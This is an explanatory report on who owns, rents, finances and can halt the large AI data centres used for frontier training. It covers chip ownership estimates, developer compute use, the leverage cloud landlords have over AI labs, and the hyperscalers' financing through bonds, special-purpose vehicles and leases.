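# Companies, states and large-scale AI computing: who owns it, who pays for it and its electricity, and who controls it

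## What AI computing consists of and who has a hand in it

Artificial intelligence runs on specialised computer chips, which companies install by the thousand in data centres that use large amounts of electricity. Compute is the capacity these chips provide for developing, training and running AI models. Frontier training, which means training the most capable models of the day, uses the most compute. Only a few companies attempt it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and these frontier developers all depend on other organisations to do it. Other companies make the chips, a different company often owns them, a utility usually supplies the power, and one or more governments have legal authority over the site or the firms. Who fills each role matters for policy because each role carries different costs and a different means of halting a training run.

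### Three uses of compute

Much of a developer's compute goes to research experiments. Its staff try out ideas at small scale, produce artificial data to train on, and train models they never release. Once they settle on a design, they carry out the final training run, in which software adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, to fit the training data. When the model is on sale, chips of the same kind compute its answers to users' requests, a process called inference.

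A recent final training run takes around 10^26 arithmetic operations, according to Ostrovsky (2026) in *What you need to know about AI energy use*. If every person on Earth did one operation a second, they would need about 400 million years to do that many. Yet the final run makes up the smaller part of what developers spend on research compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated its share at about 10% for OpenAI in 2024, and at 12% and 23% for two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax. These estimates cover only three companies and have wide error bars. Still, the cost of a final run seems to be a poor guide to the cost of developing a model, except perhaps for a follower who can learn from others which experiments to skip.

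Inference competes with research and training for the same hardware. In 2025 OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training and half for inference, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. A cluster can switch between these jobs, so an outsider who knows where a data centre is may still not know what it is doing, or for whom.

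### Why a frontier run needs so many chips at once

A large model does not fit into the memory of a single chip, and one chip would take far too long to train it. Engineers therefore divide the model and its training data among thousands of chips that work in step. On each step, every chip processes its share of the data and calculates how the model's weights should change. The chips then exchange their results over the network and all apply the same update. No chip can go on until the slowest has finished, so a single failure stalls the whole run. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Llama 3 405B, which Meta trained on 16,384 chips. That run was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Engineers frequently save the state of the run (a checkpoint) so that they can restart from the last save after a failure. Clusters have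 since grown, and *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes software that Meta built to coordinate more than 100,000 chips.

The chips need to be in one place because they have to exchange results quickly. Links inside a server carry hundreds of gigabytes a second, and links between servers carry tens of gigabytes. Over a household internet connection, a single exchange would take tens of minutes even for a modest model, while a data centre completes the entire step in under a second. A developer therefore cannot easily assemble a cluster from spare chips around the world, and has to build one or rent one from somebody who has.

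Avraham and colleagues want to change this and have made some progress. They trained a model of 8.6 billion weights in 40 days on 330 machines, most with consumer graphics cards and connected only by the internet, at 63% of the efficiency of a conventional cluster. But that model is about a fiftieth of the size of Llama 3 405B, from 2024. Linking a few large data centres is closer to what frontier developers might do, and *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) covers this case, where a single job runs on several campuses, each with its own connection to the grid.

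### From the chip to the grid connection

*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail how the parts fit together at a Meta site with 83,000 Nvidia GB200 chips. Each chip can draw up to 1,200 watts, a little more than a microwave oven. Thirty-six chips share a cabinet, or rack, with ordinary processors and network switches, and cables join the racks in pairs so that 72 chips can exchange data at the highest speed. Power comes from the public grid, and equipment converts its voltage before it reaches the main switchboards. These switchboards, of about 3 megawatts each, feed power panels, and each panel feeds a few racks. The site has five buildings, each with twelve main switchboards. Of the 150 megawatts available to Meta, the AI chips account for about 80 at the power limit the engineers first planned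 for. The rest goes to the network, storage, other processors and power losses.

That limit was deliberately set 20% below the power the chips can take, because electricity was scarcer than chips. Running each chip slightly slower left power for more of them. Meta projected that cutting each chip's power from 1,200 to 1,000 watts would lower its performance by 5% but raise the whole cluster's output by 9%.

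Nearly all this electricity ends up as heat. In a typical new AI data centre, liquid flowing through metal plates on the chips transfers the heat to water, and large chillers outside the building release the heat, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. A site of this size connects to the high-voltage transmission network or just below it, according to *The Potential Costs of AI & Data Centers*, a briefing for Montana legislators (Cappers 2026). Many sites keep diesel generators for emergencies. Some also have gas turbines that supply them directly rather than through the public grid, which the industry calls behind-the-meter generation.

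Chips that work in step pause together to exchange results, and their power draw drops sharply each time. The draw of a run on 50,000 chips might swing between 35 and 7 megawatts within milliseconds, according to *EasyRider* (2026). Grid operators have to keep supply equal to demand at every moment, which such swings make difficult. Meta steadies the draw by making the chips do unneeded calculations during the pauses, using up to 800 watts per chip, which wastes some electricity.

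### Measuring compute and electricity

Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, and multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as the H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. The unit measures only peak speed, so the H800, which Nvidia designed around US export rules for sale in China, counts as a full H100 although its memory and network links are worse. Denain and Wu assume that it does less useful training work for that reason.

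Electrical capacity is the other common measure. IT power is the capacity, in megawatts, that a data centre's computing hardware needs, excluding cooling. Multiplying it by the power usage effectiveness, or PUE, gives the power of the whole facility. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) assumes a peak PUE of about 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others, unless evidence about a particular site suggests otherwise.

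A training run on 50,000 chips of 1,000 watts each would need 50 megawatts for the chips alone. The rest of the hardware might bring the IT power to 85 megawatts, and at a PUE of 1.2 the whole site would need 102 megawatts.

Megawatts measure power, the rate at which the site draws electricity. Energy is power multiplied by time, so a site that draws one megawatt for one hour uses one megawatt-hour. If the imaginary site drew its 102 megawatts continuously for 90 days, it would use about 220,000 megawatt-hours. Epoch AI estimates that real sites average 60–80% of their capacity because of idle time and maintenance.

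Electricity bills usually depend on both quantities. *Large Load Tariff Whitepaper* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) breaks a large customer's bill into a small fixed charge, a demand charge for each kilowatt of the customer's highest draw, and an energy charge for each kilowatt-hour. A site that draws 200 megawatts half the time uses the same energy in a month as one that draws 100 megawatts steadily. Under such a tariff it would pay twice the demand charge, because the utility has to keep lines and power plants ready for 200 megawatts. Georgia Power's main tariff for large users, however, has no separate demand charge.

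### The parties to a training run

Suppose the 50,000 chips are in an American cloud company's data centre in a European country, and an American frontier developer rents them for the 90 days. The developer pays the rent with money from its investors and customers. The cloud company uses the rent to pay the electricity supplier and to repay whoever lent it the money for the chips. It had already paid the chip maker before the run began. Governments tax many of these payments and sometimes subsidise the data centre.

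"Chip maker" is shorthand for a chain of companies. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), Nvidia and a few others design the chips, TSMC in Taiwan fabricates nearly all the advanced ones, three firms make most of the memory, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines. Any of these companies can prevent a run by failing to deliver, and their governments can forbid a sale, as the United States has done with many advanced chips for China since 2022. Suppliers and their governments have less control once the chips are installed, but a government can still try to reach them through the company that operates them. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) treats this route as a complement to export controls.

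The cloud company owns the chips. The largest owners of data centres, the hyperscalers, are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and, by some counts, Oracle. In other cases, outside investors may own part of a site through a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company set up to own and borrow against one project. An owner that also operates the site can stop the run by shutting the developer out, subject to their contract. Heim and colleagues, in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), argue that governments could use this position by having compute providers protect models from theft, keep records, check what customers are doing and cut off those who break the rules.

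The developer rents the hardware, decides what to train on it and can stop a training run at any time, though it may still owe the rent. Google DeepMind does not rent from an outside company in this way, because its parent company owns much of the hardware it uses.

The electricity supplier may also be several companies, because in some American states a customer can buy power from one firm and have the local utility deliver it. If the utility cannot or will not connect the site, the run cannot start there. In a shortage, Cappers explains, system operators can disconnect customers to save the rest of the network. Because of checkpoints, an outage of a few hours would delay the developer by those hours plus the time needed to repeat a little work. Losing the cluster for good would be far worse, because the developer would have to find a similar one.

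In this example, the host country has legal authority over what happens on its territory, and the United States has legal authority over its own companies abroad. Either might order the cloud company to end the run. Richardson and colleagues point out that whether the company obeys depends on the state's power to enforce the order, the company's cooperation and agreements between governments.

### Owning, paying and controlling

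Owning compute, paying for it and controlling it are three different things. The owner holds legal title to the chips, as the cloud company does here. The developer pays much of the cost of this run but will own none of the hardware when the 90 days are over. Whoever controls compute can decide what the chips run, or stop them. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) ties control to day-to-day operation, so that a party has control if it can observe the system, make decisions about it and carry them out.

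Most of the parties involved in a training run have only the power to stop it. A utility can end the run by cutting the electricity, but it has no say in what the model learns and gets no copy of the weights. The developer chooses the data and the design, but only as long as the others let the run continue.

Any of these roles can belong to a private company, a public body, or a company that a state owns or directs. Private companies raise their own money and answer to their shareholders. Public bodies, such as ministries and state universities, are part of the state or depend on it, and spend mostly public money. Alps, at the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, is a public supercomputer. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes how researchers trained language models on it with up to 4,096 chips. A state-owned company, such as China Telecom,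 is a separate legal entity that can borrow and trade as a private firm does, but the government holds enough of its shares to control it. A government may also direct a company it does not own, by telling it what to build or whom to serve. A company's nationality alone does not show whether a state owns or directs it. Epoch AI's count of chips under "China", for example, covers companies based there, whoever owns them.

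Several governments want sovereign compute, meaning compute that they own or that falls under their law and control, to depend less on foreign companies. If a state pays for and owns a data centre on its own soil but hires a foreign cloud company to run it, the company's home government also has a legal claim to authority over what happens inside, according to Richardson and colleagues.

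## Who owns the chips, who uses them and what an owner can refuse

Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, own most of the world's AI chips. At the end of 2025 they held 71% of the computing power that Epoch AI tracks, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all the chips they use, mostly from these five companies, and some of the companies they rent from also compete with them.

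### The largest owners

Google has the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Almost 4 million of these come from TPUs, the chips Google designs for itself, though the figure could be between 3.1 and 4.5 million. The other four hyperscalers rely mainly on Nvidia. Meta had about 2.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

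The sixth-largest owner of Nvidia chips is probably CoreWeave, with about 850,000 H100-equivalents. It is a "neocloud", the industry's term for a newer company that does little except rent out AI chips. SpaceXAI, which develops the Grok models, had about 550,000. It used to be called xAI and now belongs to the rocket company SpaceX. Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the total, less than any one of the top American hyperscalers. Much of the remainder is hard to break down by owner, but dozens of smaller neoclouds may hold the largest part of it. Some of them take part in "sovereign AI" projects, which governments promote but companies usually own.

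The hyperscalers rent out some of their chips, give some to their own AI laboratories and use others to run existing products. Meta and Google, for example, use a great deal of compute for recommender systems, large models that choose which posts and advertisements people see. Epoch AI cannot tell which of the three uses is the largest. The mix differs between companies, since Oracle rents out most of its AI chips and Meta has no cloud business.

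### How analysts count the chips

No public register lists the owners of AI chips, so Epoch AI uses each maker's revenue and typical prices to estimate how many chips it sold, then assigns those chips to owners. It assigns all the chips that Google and Amazon design to those two companies. Nvidia's chips are harder to assign because Nvidia has many customers and discloses little about them. Nvidia has reported several times that large cloud companies bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, but not how much each of them bought.

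For the period to January 2025, Bloomberg analysts estimated that Microsoft accounted for 19% of Nvidia's revenue, Meta for 9.3%, Amazon for 7.5% and Google for 5.6%. The research firm Omdia estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 of Nvidia's AI chips in 2024, over twice as many as Meta, the next largest buyer. Epoch's analysts combine such estimates and check them against the companies' capital spending (spending on lasting assets such as chips and buildings).

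That check led the analysts to raise their estimate of Meta's share of Nvidia's data-centre sales from about 11% in 2024 to about 13% in 2025. If the share had stayed at 11%, Nvidia's chips would have taken a smaller part of Meta's capital spending than the year before, which seemed unlikely when AI was driving that spending up. The analysts also allow for hyperscalers paying perhaps 5–10% less for a server than other customers do, so that a hyperscaler's money buys 3–6% more chips than the average price would suggest.

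Any of these inputs could be wrong, so the analysts give each one a range. A computer picks a value from every range, adds up the chips for each owner, and repeats this many times. The published figure is the median result, and the published range leaves out the lowest and highest 5% of results. CoreWeave publishes its power capacity, which makes it possible to test part of the method. The analysts estimated its chips from this capacity. At ordinary rental prices, those chips would have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025, compared with CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion.

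The estimates have known weaknesses. They count a chip when its maker books the sale, which can be weeks or months before anyone switches it on. They leave out the chips that Microsoft and Meta design for themselves. They define ownership loosely, for instance by assigning all of Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, to SpaceXAI, although outside investors own part of it. They have also contained errors. In April 2026 Epoch AI (2026) found that it had counted about a million H100-equivalents twice, once under Oracle and once under "Other". An error of this size would make a true share of 71% look like 68%. The hyperscalers clearly own most of the compute, but a change of a few points from one quarter to the next may not reflect a real change in ownership.

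It is also unclear whether their share will keep rising. They own about 60% of the Nvidia compute but 71% overall, because Google and Amazon have so many chips of their own design. In the quarter that ended in January 2026, Nvidia's sales to other customers grew faster than its sales to them.

### Private and public owners

Pilz and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, compiled a dataset of 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025, each with at least 1% of the performance of the largest one at the time. Companies owned 40% of the dataset's total performance in 2019 and 80% in 2025, while the share owned by governments and universities fell. About 75% of the performance was in the United States and 15% in China.

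These percentages describe the machines that the researchers could find, which they think make up only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance. Public laboratories usually announce their machines, while companies often have reasons not to, so the true private share in 2025 may well have been above 80%. Undisclosed machines also affect the comparison between countries. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used Epoch AI's data on large clusters, treats the Chinese figures as a lower bound because so little is public.

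### Shares by country

In October 2026, Epoch AI used customs records to estimate that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

That is about twice the 5% that Chinese companies own in the same organisation's ownership data. Smuggling may explain much of the difference. The 5% excludes Nvidia chips smuggled into China in breach of American export controls. Epoch AI separately estimates these at 300,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025. If the world total was about 20 million, adding them would raise China's share to between 7% and 13%. None of these figures for China includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, a practice American rules still allowed in early 2026. Of the two American figures, 71% and 72%, one is the share that five companies own anywhere in the world, and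 the other is the share located in the United States, whoever owns it.

Vili Lehdonvirta, Zoe Jay Hawkins and Boxi Wu of Oxford University searched the customer websites of nine leading cloud companies to find where each offers AI chips, The Decoder reports. They counted cloud regions, which are clusters of large, connected data centres, rather than individual chips. They found 225 regions, 132 of which had AI chips, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. American companies ran 87 of the 132, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six. The 132 were spread over 33 countries, 24 of which had chips suitable for training.

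China's share is much higher here, at 30%, because a region with a few thousand chips counts as much as one with hundreds of thousands. The count also covers only public clouds, which sell to anyone. The OECD, which worked with the Oxford group on a related paper, distinguishes these from government-funded facilities and from private clusters, such as those Meta builds for its own use. The researchers examined the websites of nine companies, which together hold about 70% of the market for public cloud services of all kinds. GZERO Media misreported this as nine companies controlling about 70% of the market for AI computing hubs. The study is a poor guide to how much compute each country has and is most useful for showing how many countries depend on a foreign operator.

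### The largest sites

The chips for frontier training are in a few very large data centres. The table combines Epoch AI's estimates of power capacity in November 2026 with its June estimates of owners and users.

| Site | IT power, November 2026 | Planned IT power | Owner | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW (2028) | Amazon | Anthropic |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | 946 MW | 1,531 MW (2027) | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic |
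| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 824 MW | under 1,531 MW | Oracle | OpenAI |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | under 824 MW | 2,263 MW (2028) | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft |
| Stargate New Mexico | under 824 MW | 1,750 MW (2028) | Oracle | OpenAI |
| Hyperion | under 824 MW | 1,632 MW (2028) | Meta | Meta |

Only Hyperion has the same company as its owner and its sole user. (Cursor, one of the tenants of Colossus 2, makes a programming tool.)

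The ranking of the largest data centres is uncertain. About 80% of estimates of this kind fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, so New Carlisle could plausibly have from 740 to 1,450 megawatts. The ranking also changes with the measure. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Colossus 2 is the world's largest AI data centre by computing power and that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 7% as much. Colossus 2 can rank above New Carlisle because it gets more computing from each megawatt. Amazon first equipped New Carlisle with its own Trainium2 chips, which provide about 750 H100-equivalents per megawatt, while Nvidia's newer GB200 provides about 1,200.

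The computing power of whichever site is largest has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, when Colossus 1, an older SpaceXAI site in Memphis, started up. New Carlisle, Meta's Prometheus and a Microsoft site in Atlanta have each been the largest at some point since then.

### Who uses the compute

Epoch AI also estimates how much compute five frontier developers were using in December 2025 for research, training and inference combined, because a list of owners does not show who trains the models.

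| Developer | Compute used (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX |

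The figure for OpenAI has the best evidence. The company disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) calculates how many chips that much power would run. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion and the going rental prices gave 1.64 million H100-equivalents, very close to the first result.

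The estimate for Anthropic starts from a memo OpenAI wrote for its investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI may have wanted to make its rival look small, but Anthropic's reported cloud spending in 2025 suggests an even lower figure. That spending was 42% of OpenAI's, whereas 1.4 gigawatts is about three-quarters of OpenAI's 1.9. The two comparisons could be consistent if Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for it because many of its chips are Amazon's and Google's own designs. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are hard to estimate because outsiders do not know how many of their parent companies' chips they get. Google says that about half of its computing for machine learning goes to its cloud business, and the other half has to serve both DeepMind and products such as search.

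The five medians add up to about 6.1 million. The five developers' share of the world's compute depends on how many of the chips sold by the end of 2025 were already running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates total sales at about 20 million H100-equivalents. If installation takes three months, around 16 million were running and the five developers used 38% of them. If it takes six months, only about 12 million were running and the share rises to 51%. The newsletter's conclusion that the five probably had less than half therefore seems right, but their share could have been slightly over half if installation was slow.

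Much of the remaining compute probably goes to recommender systems, smaller developers of language models, and openly released models. Some goes to AI for images, biology and robotics. So a government that wanted to oversee frontier training would have no reason to watch every large cluster, but it would need to know which ones the five were using.

### How fast the developers' share could grow

OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 18% of the world's operating compute at the end of 2025, and they have been growing faster than everyone else. In an illustration from Epoch AI, the two start with a 20% share and quadruple their compute every year, while the world's total triples. Their share would then grow by a factor of 4/3 each year and double every ln 2 / ln(4/3) ≈ 2.4 years. It would reach 80% after 4.8 years, and after 5.6 years the two companies would need all of the world's compute.

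Figures from late 2026 suggest that the gap in growth rates has persisted. Josh You (2026), in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, found that OpenAI's spending was tripling annually while Anthropic's was quadrupling, reaching nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, by Epoch AI's count. If the two developers quadrupled their compute each year while the total grew at that rate, their share would double in 1.6 years instead of 2.4.

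Growth in total AI computing power is unlikely to speed up much on its own. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. Once AI developers had absorbed most of the existing supply, they could keep quadrupling their computing power each year only if chip factories and cloud companies expanded at the same rate. Even with cheaper and better chips, the industry's capital spending would have to more than double every year. That spending was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output, and took up most of the hyperscalers' operating profits. Epoch AI considers such growth feasible only if AI starts to speed up the economy dramatically.

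OpenAI's plans suggest a modest slowdown in the growth of its power capacity. It has forecast capacity in the low double digits of gigawatts for 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, its capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year, down from about threefold in 2024 and 2025. The other large developers also want more chips. DeepMind and Meta's laboratory have parent companies that can reserve chips for them before offering any to tenants.

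### What a landlord can do to a tenant

A cloud company decides how many chips to offer a developer, at what price and on what terms, and whether to renew the contract when it ends. The number of chips probably matters most at present, because developers are growing so quickly. OpenAI's computing capacity grew from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts during 2025. If its cloud companies had honoured every existing contract but refused to sign new ones, it would have ended the year with about a third of the capacity it actually had.

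Owners with their own AI laboratories constantly choose between renting out chips and keeping them. DeepMind cannot use the chips that Google rents to Anthropic. Google has still rented Anthropic large numbers of them, and in April 2026 it agreed to supply more over several years. But it could offer Anthropic less in the next agreement if compute became scarcer, or if it came to value DeepMind's lead more than the rent.

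Scarcity also lets chip owners charge more. Rental prices for AI chips rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, which Epoch AI attributes largely to demand from OpenAI and Anthropic. A developer with a long fixed-price contract avoids such an increase on the chips it already rents, but it pays the higher price for new ones, which may soon outnumber the old.

Cloud companies also set conditions on what customers may do with the hardware. Small customers have to accept the standard conditions, but a developer that spends billions of dollars a year can negotiate its own. The conditions are therefore probably weakest for the customers who train frontier models.

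Cloud companies have more direct control over the chips they use when they sell access to a developer's models. For example, a business can buy access to OpenAI's models from Microsoft, which runs them on its own hardware. According to Epoch AI, these sales may use up to a quarter as much compute as OpenAI's own fleet. OpenAI probably cannot move those chips to research when it wants to. It received 20% of the revenue from these sales until the two companies renegotiated their agreement in April 2026, and has received none since.

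Losing access to an entire site would hurt a developer most. At the end of 2025, New Carlisle held about 470,000 H100-equivalents, presumably all or nearly all for Anthropic. That was about 40% of the compute Anthropic used. If Amazon had shut Anthropic out, Anthropic would also have had to adapt its Trainium software to run it on a different kind of chip.

### What holds a landlord back

Contracts are the most obvious limit on an owner's power to refuse a customer. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its compute for several years at a time, so the same chips stay in its fleet while it adds new ones. An owner that wanted to stop renting to OpenAI would have to wait for the contract to end or face a claim for damages.

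The large developers have also taken on more suppliers. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and it signed with Google in 2025 and Amazon in February 2026. Anthropic, which already used Amazon and Google, added CoreWeave and SpaceX in 2026. A developer with four or five suppliers can survive a dispute with any one of them, although losing the largest would do much more damage than losing the smallest.

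Some chip owners need a single customer about as much as that customer needs them. OpenAI is Oracle's largest cloud customer, and around half of the Nvidia chips Oracle bought in the first nine months of 2025 seem to have gone to the Abilene site, where OpenAI is the only listed user. Amazon depends on Anthropic in a similar way. Epoch AI finds it plausible that Anthropic used 58% of the Trainium2 capacity Amazon had deployed by early 2026. If Anthropic left, Amazon would have to find new customers for a chip that few others rent in such quantities.

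This dependence extends to the chip makers. In its annual report to American securities regulators for the financial year that ended in January 2026, Nvidia said that one "AI research and deployment company" had accounted for a "meaningful amount" of its revenue by buying cloud services from its customers. This is very likely OpenAI, which describes itself in those words. Businesses often disclose a customer that brings in more than 10% of their revenue, but Nvidia does not say whether this one does. OpenAI is mainly a customer of Nvidia's customers, so if it cut back, the cloud companies would have less reason to buy chips, and Nvidia would lose sales even if none of its own contracts had changed.

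Many companies that own chips also rent them. Microsoft rents some of its compute from neoclouds and passes it on to its own customers. Meta has signed large compute deals with Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Even Google, which has more chips than anyone else, rents some from SpaceX. A company known for cutting off its rivals might find it harder to rent from them when it runs short.

### Colossus 1

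SpaceXAI competes directly with Anthropic, but by May 2026 it had agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. The capacity of Colossus 1 equals about half the compute SpaceXAI was using for its own models in December 2025. SpaceXAI was also planning to expand Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, so it could rent out Colossus 1 and still have more compute than before.

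Anthropic is to pay up to $15 billion a year, over twice its entire cloud bill for 2025. Epoch AI says this may include a large premium, and a rough calculation suggests the same. At the 2025 rental price of about $2 an hour for an H100, $15 billion would pay for some 860,000 H100-equivalents for a year. That is about as many as the two sites together held in April 2026, and Anthropic is getting only part of Colossus 2. The general rise in rents accounts for some of the difference. Anthropic's part of Colossus 2 may also grow as the site expands, which would lower the price per chip.

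The lease gives SpaceX some power over Anthropic, a competitor. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic was spending on compute at an annual rate of about $40 billion, and rent for the two sites could make up more than a third of that spending. Anthropic would struggle to replace the capacity quickly if SpaceX ended the lease or declined to renew it. SpaceX would lose up to $15 billion a year in rent until it found another use for the chips.

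Whether SpaceX or Anthropic could more easily do without the other depends largely on the market. While chips are scarce, SpaceX could probably find a new customer within weeks, or give the chips to its own researchers. In a glut, it would have trouble finding anyone to pay as much, and Anthropic could rent more cheaply elsewhere. The market in 2026 favoured the chip owners. A developer that signed a long contract that year secured its supply, but may have to keep paying a high price after rents have fallen.

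A developer can also reduce its dependence by buying its own chips. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly considered this, and Anthropic planned to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026 from Broadcom, which supplies them to Google. No cloud provider could then rent those chips to another customer. Anthropic would still need a building and a power supply for them, and it would have to pay for the chips up front instead of renting them by the hour.

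## How companies pay for the computing

Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company Alphabet forecast combined capital spending of up to $740 billion for 2026, compared with about $410 billion in 2025. They used to pay for most of this spending from the cash their businesses brought in. By the third quarter of 2026, only Microsoft still brought in enough, and the others were borrowing more, signing longer leases or selling new shares. If demand for AI disappoints, who loses money on a data centre will depend on how it was financed.

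### Profits

In October 2026 Microsoft lowered its forecast from $175 billion to $170 billion, while Amazon and Alphabet kept theirs, according to Asianet Newsable's *Big Tech Capex Scorecard* (2026). Alphabet's range dates from July, when NDTV Profit's *Amazon, Microsoft Double Down On AI Spending, Easing Chip Sector Concerns* reported it. Microsoft's accounting year ends in June, so its forecast may not cover the same months as the others. The cash-flow figures in the table come from the Financial Times, as reported in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Reuters compiled the lease figures, which appear in The Spokesman-Review's *AI data-center race builds $1 trillion lease burden for Big Tech* (2026).

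| Company | Capital spending forecast, 2026 | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 | Leases signed but not begun, mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | −$33.5 billion | $137 billion |
| Alphabet | $195–205 billion | −$9.1 billion | $85 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | +$18.6 billion | $329 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | −$2.1 billion | $279 billion |

Free cash flow is the cash a business brings in minus its capital spending. It can be negative in a profitable company, because accountants spread the price of a server over the years of its use, while the supplier wants the money at once. Amazon made a net profit of $20.7 billion in the same quarter. (Asianet Newsable gives a much smaller cash shortfall for Amazon, $7.6 billion, which is probably the total for twelve months.)

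When a company pays from its own cash, its existing shareholders bear the loss. Nobody can demand repayment, but the company is left with idle hardware and has spent money it could have paid out in dividends. Shareholders seem to have noticed this risk, as the four companies lost almost $900 billion of market value after they published these results.

Spending will probably grow again in 2027. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects the company to spend "meaningfully more" than in 2026, and if the trend in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) continues, the hyperscalers will together spend over $1 trillion. Nvidia (2026) expects $1.3 trillion from the five largest. Nvidia has a reason to be optimistic because it sells them chips, but S&P Global Ratings has published a similar figure.

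### Bonds

Meta sold $30 billion of bonds in October 2025 and received orders for $125 billion, on a day when its shares fell by as much as 14%. NDTV Profit's *Meta Defies AI Spending Gloom With Its Record-Breaking Bond Sale* explains why the two groups of investors reacted so differently. Bondholders receive fixed payments and gain nothing extra if AI succeeds, so they mainly care whether Meta can repay them. Its operations had brought in $30 billion of cash that quarter. An ordinary corporate bond is a claim on the whole company, so Meta would have to repay it from advertising income even if the new data centres stood empty, and shareholders would take losses before bondholders did.

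This protection is weaker at a company with more debt and less income. Oracle's borrowings in May 2026 were about 4.4 times its yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation, or 5.7 times including the leases already on its books. Its free cash flow turned negative before any other hyperscaler's, and the company does not expect it to be positive again until 2028.

### Special-purpose vehicles and private credit

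A company that wants a data centre without borrowing the money itself can have a special-purpose vehicle build it. Outside investors put in some of the money, and the vehicle borrows the rest. It then leases the finished site to the company and uses the rent to repay the debt. Much of the lending is private credit, meaning loans from investment funds rather than from banks or the public bond market.

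Hyperion, Meta's large site in Louisiana, belongs to a financing vehicle that was to take on tens of billions of dollars of debt, according to Investor.bg's *Oracle оглавява вълната от наеми на центрове за данни*. Meta set up the vehicle in a $27 billion financing deal with Blue Owl Capital, a large private-credit firm. Epoch AI lists Hyperion under Meta, although Meta is legally its tenant.

The lease determines who would bear the loss. If Meta has to pay rent for as long as the debt lasts, its shareholders bear most of the risk, much as they would if Meta had issued a bond. But some data-centre leases let the tenant avoid future payments under certain conditions, and a tenant that did so would leave the vehicle's investors and lenders with an empty building.

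Investors have begun to finance the chips in the same way. In October 2026 SpaceX announced that an affiliate of the investment firm Apollo would buy AI chips and servers and lease them to SpaceX, with principal payments totaling about $40 billion. If SpaceX defaulted, Apollo's affiliate would have to find a new user for second-hand chips, which lose value much faster than buildings.

### Leases and other promises

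By mid-2026, the five hyperscalers, including Oracle, had signed about $1.09 trillion of leases that had not yet begun. This was nearly four times the lease debt on their balance sheets, because accounting rules generally keep a lease off the balance sheet until the building is ready to use. The companies disclose these commitments in the notes to their accounts, and rating agencies may already count some of them.

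The two totals are not directly comparable because the $1.09 trillion is the sum of all future payments, while a balance sheet records what those payments are worth today. For example, rent of $1 billion a year for 15 years adds up to $15 billion, but at an interest rate of 6% it is worth $9.7 billion today.

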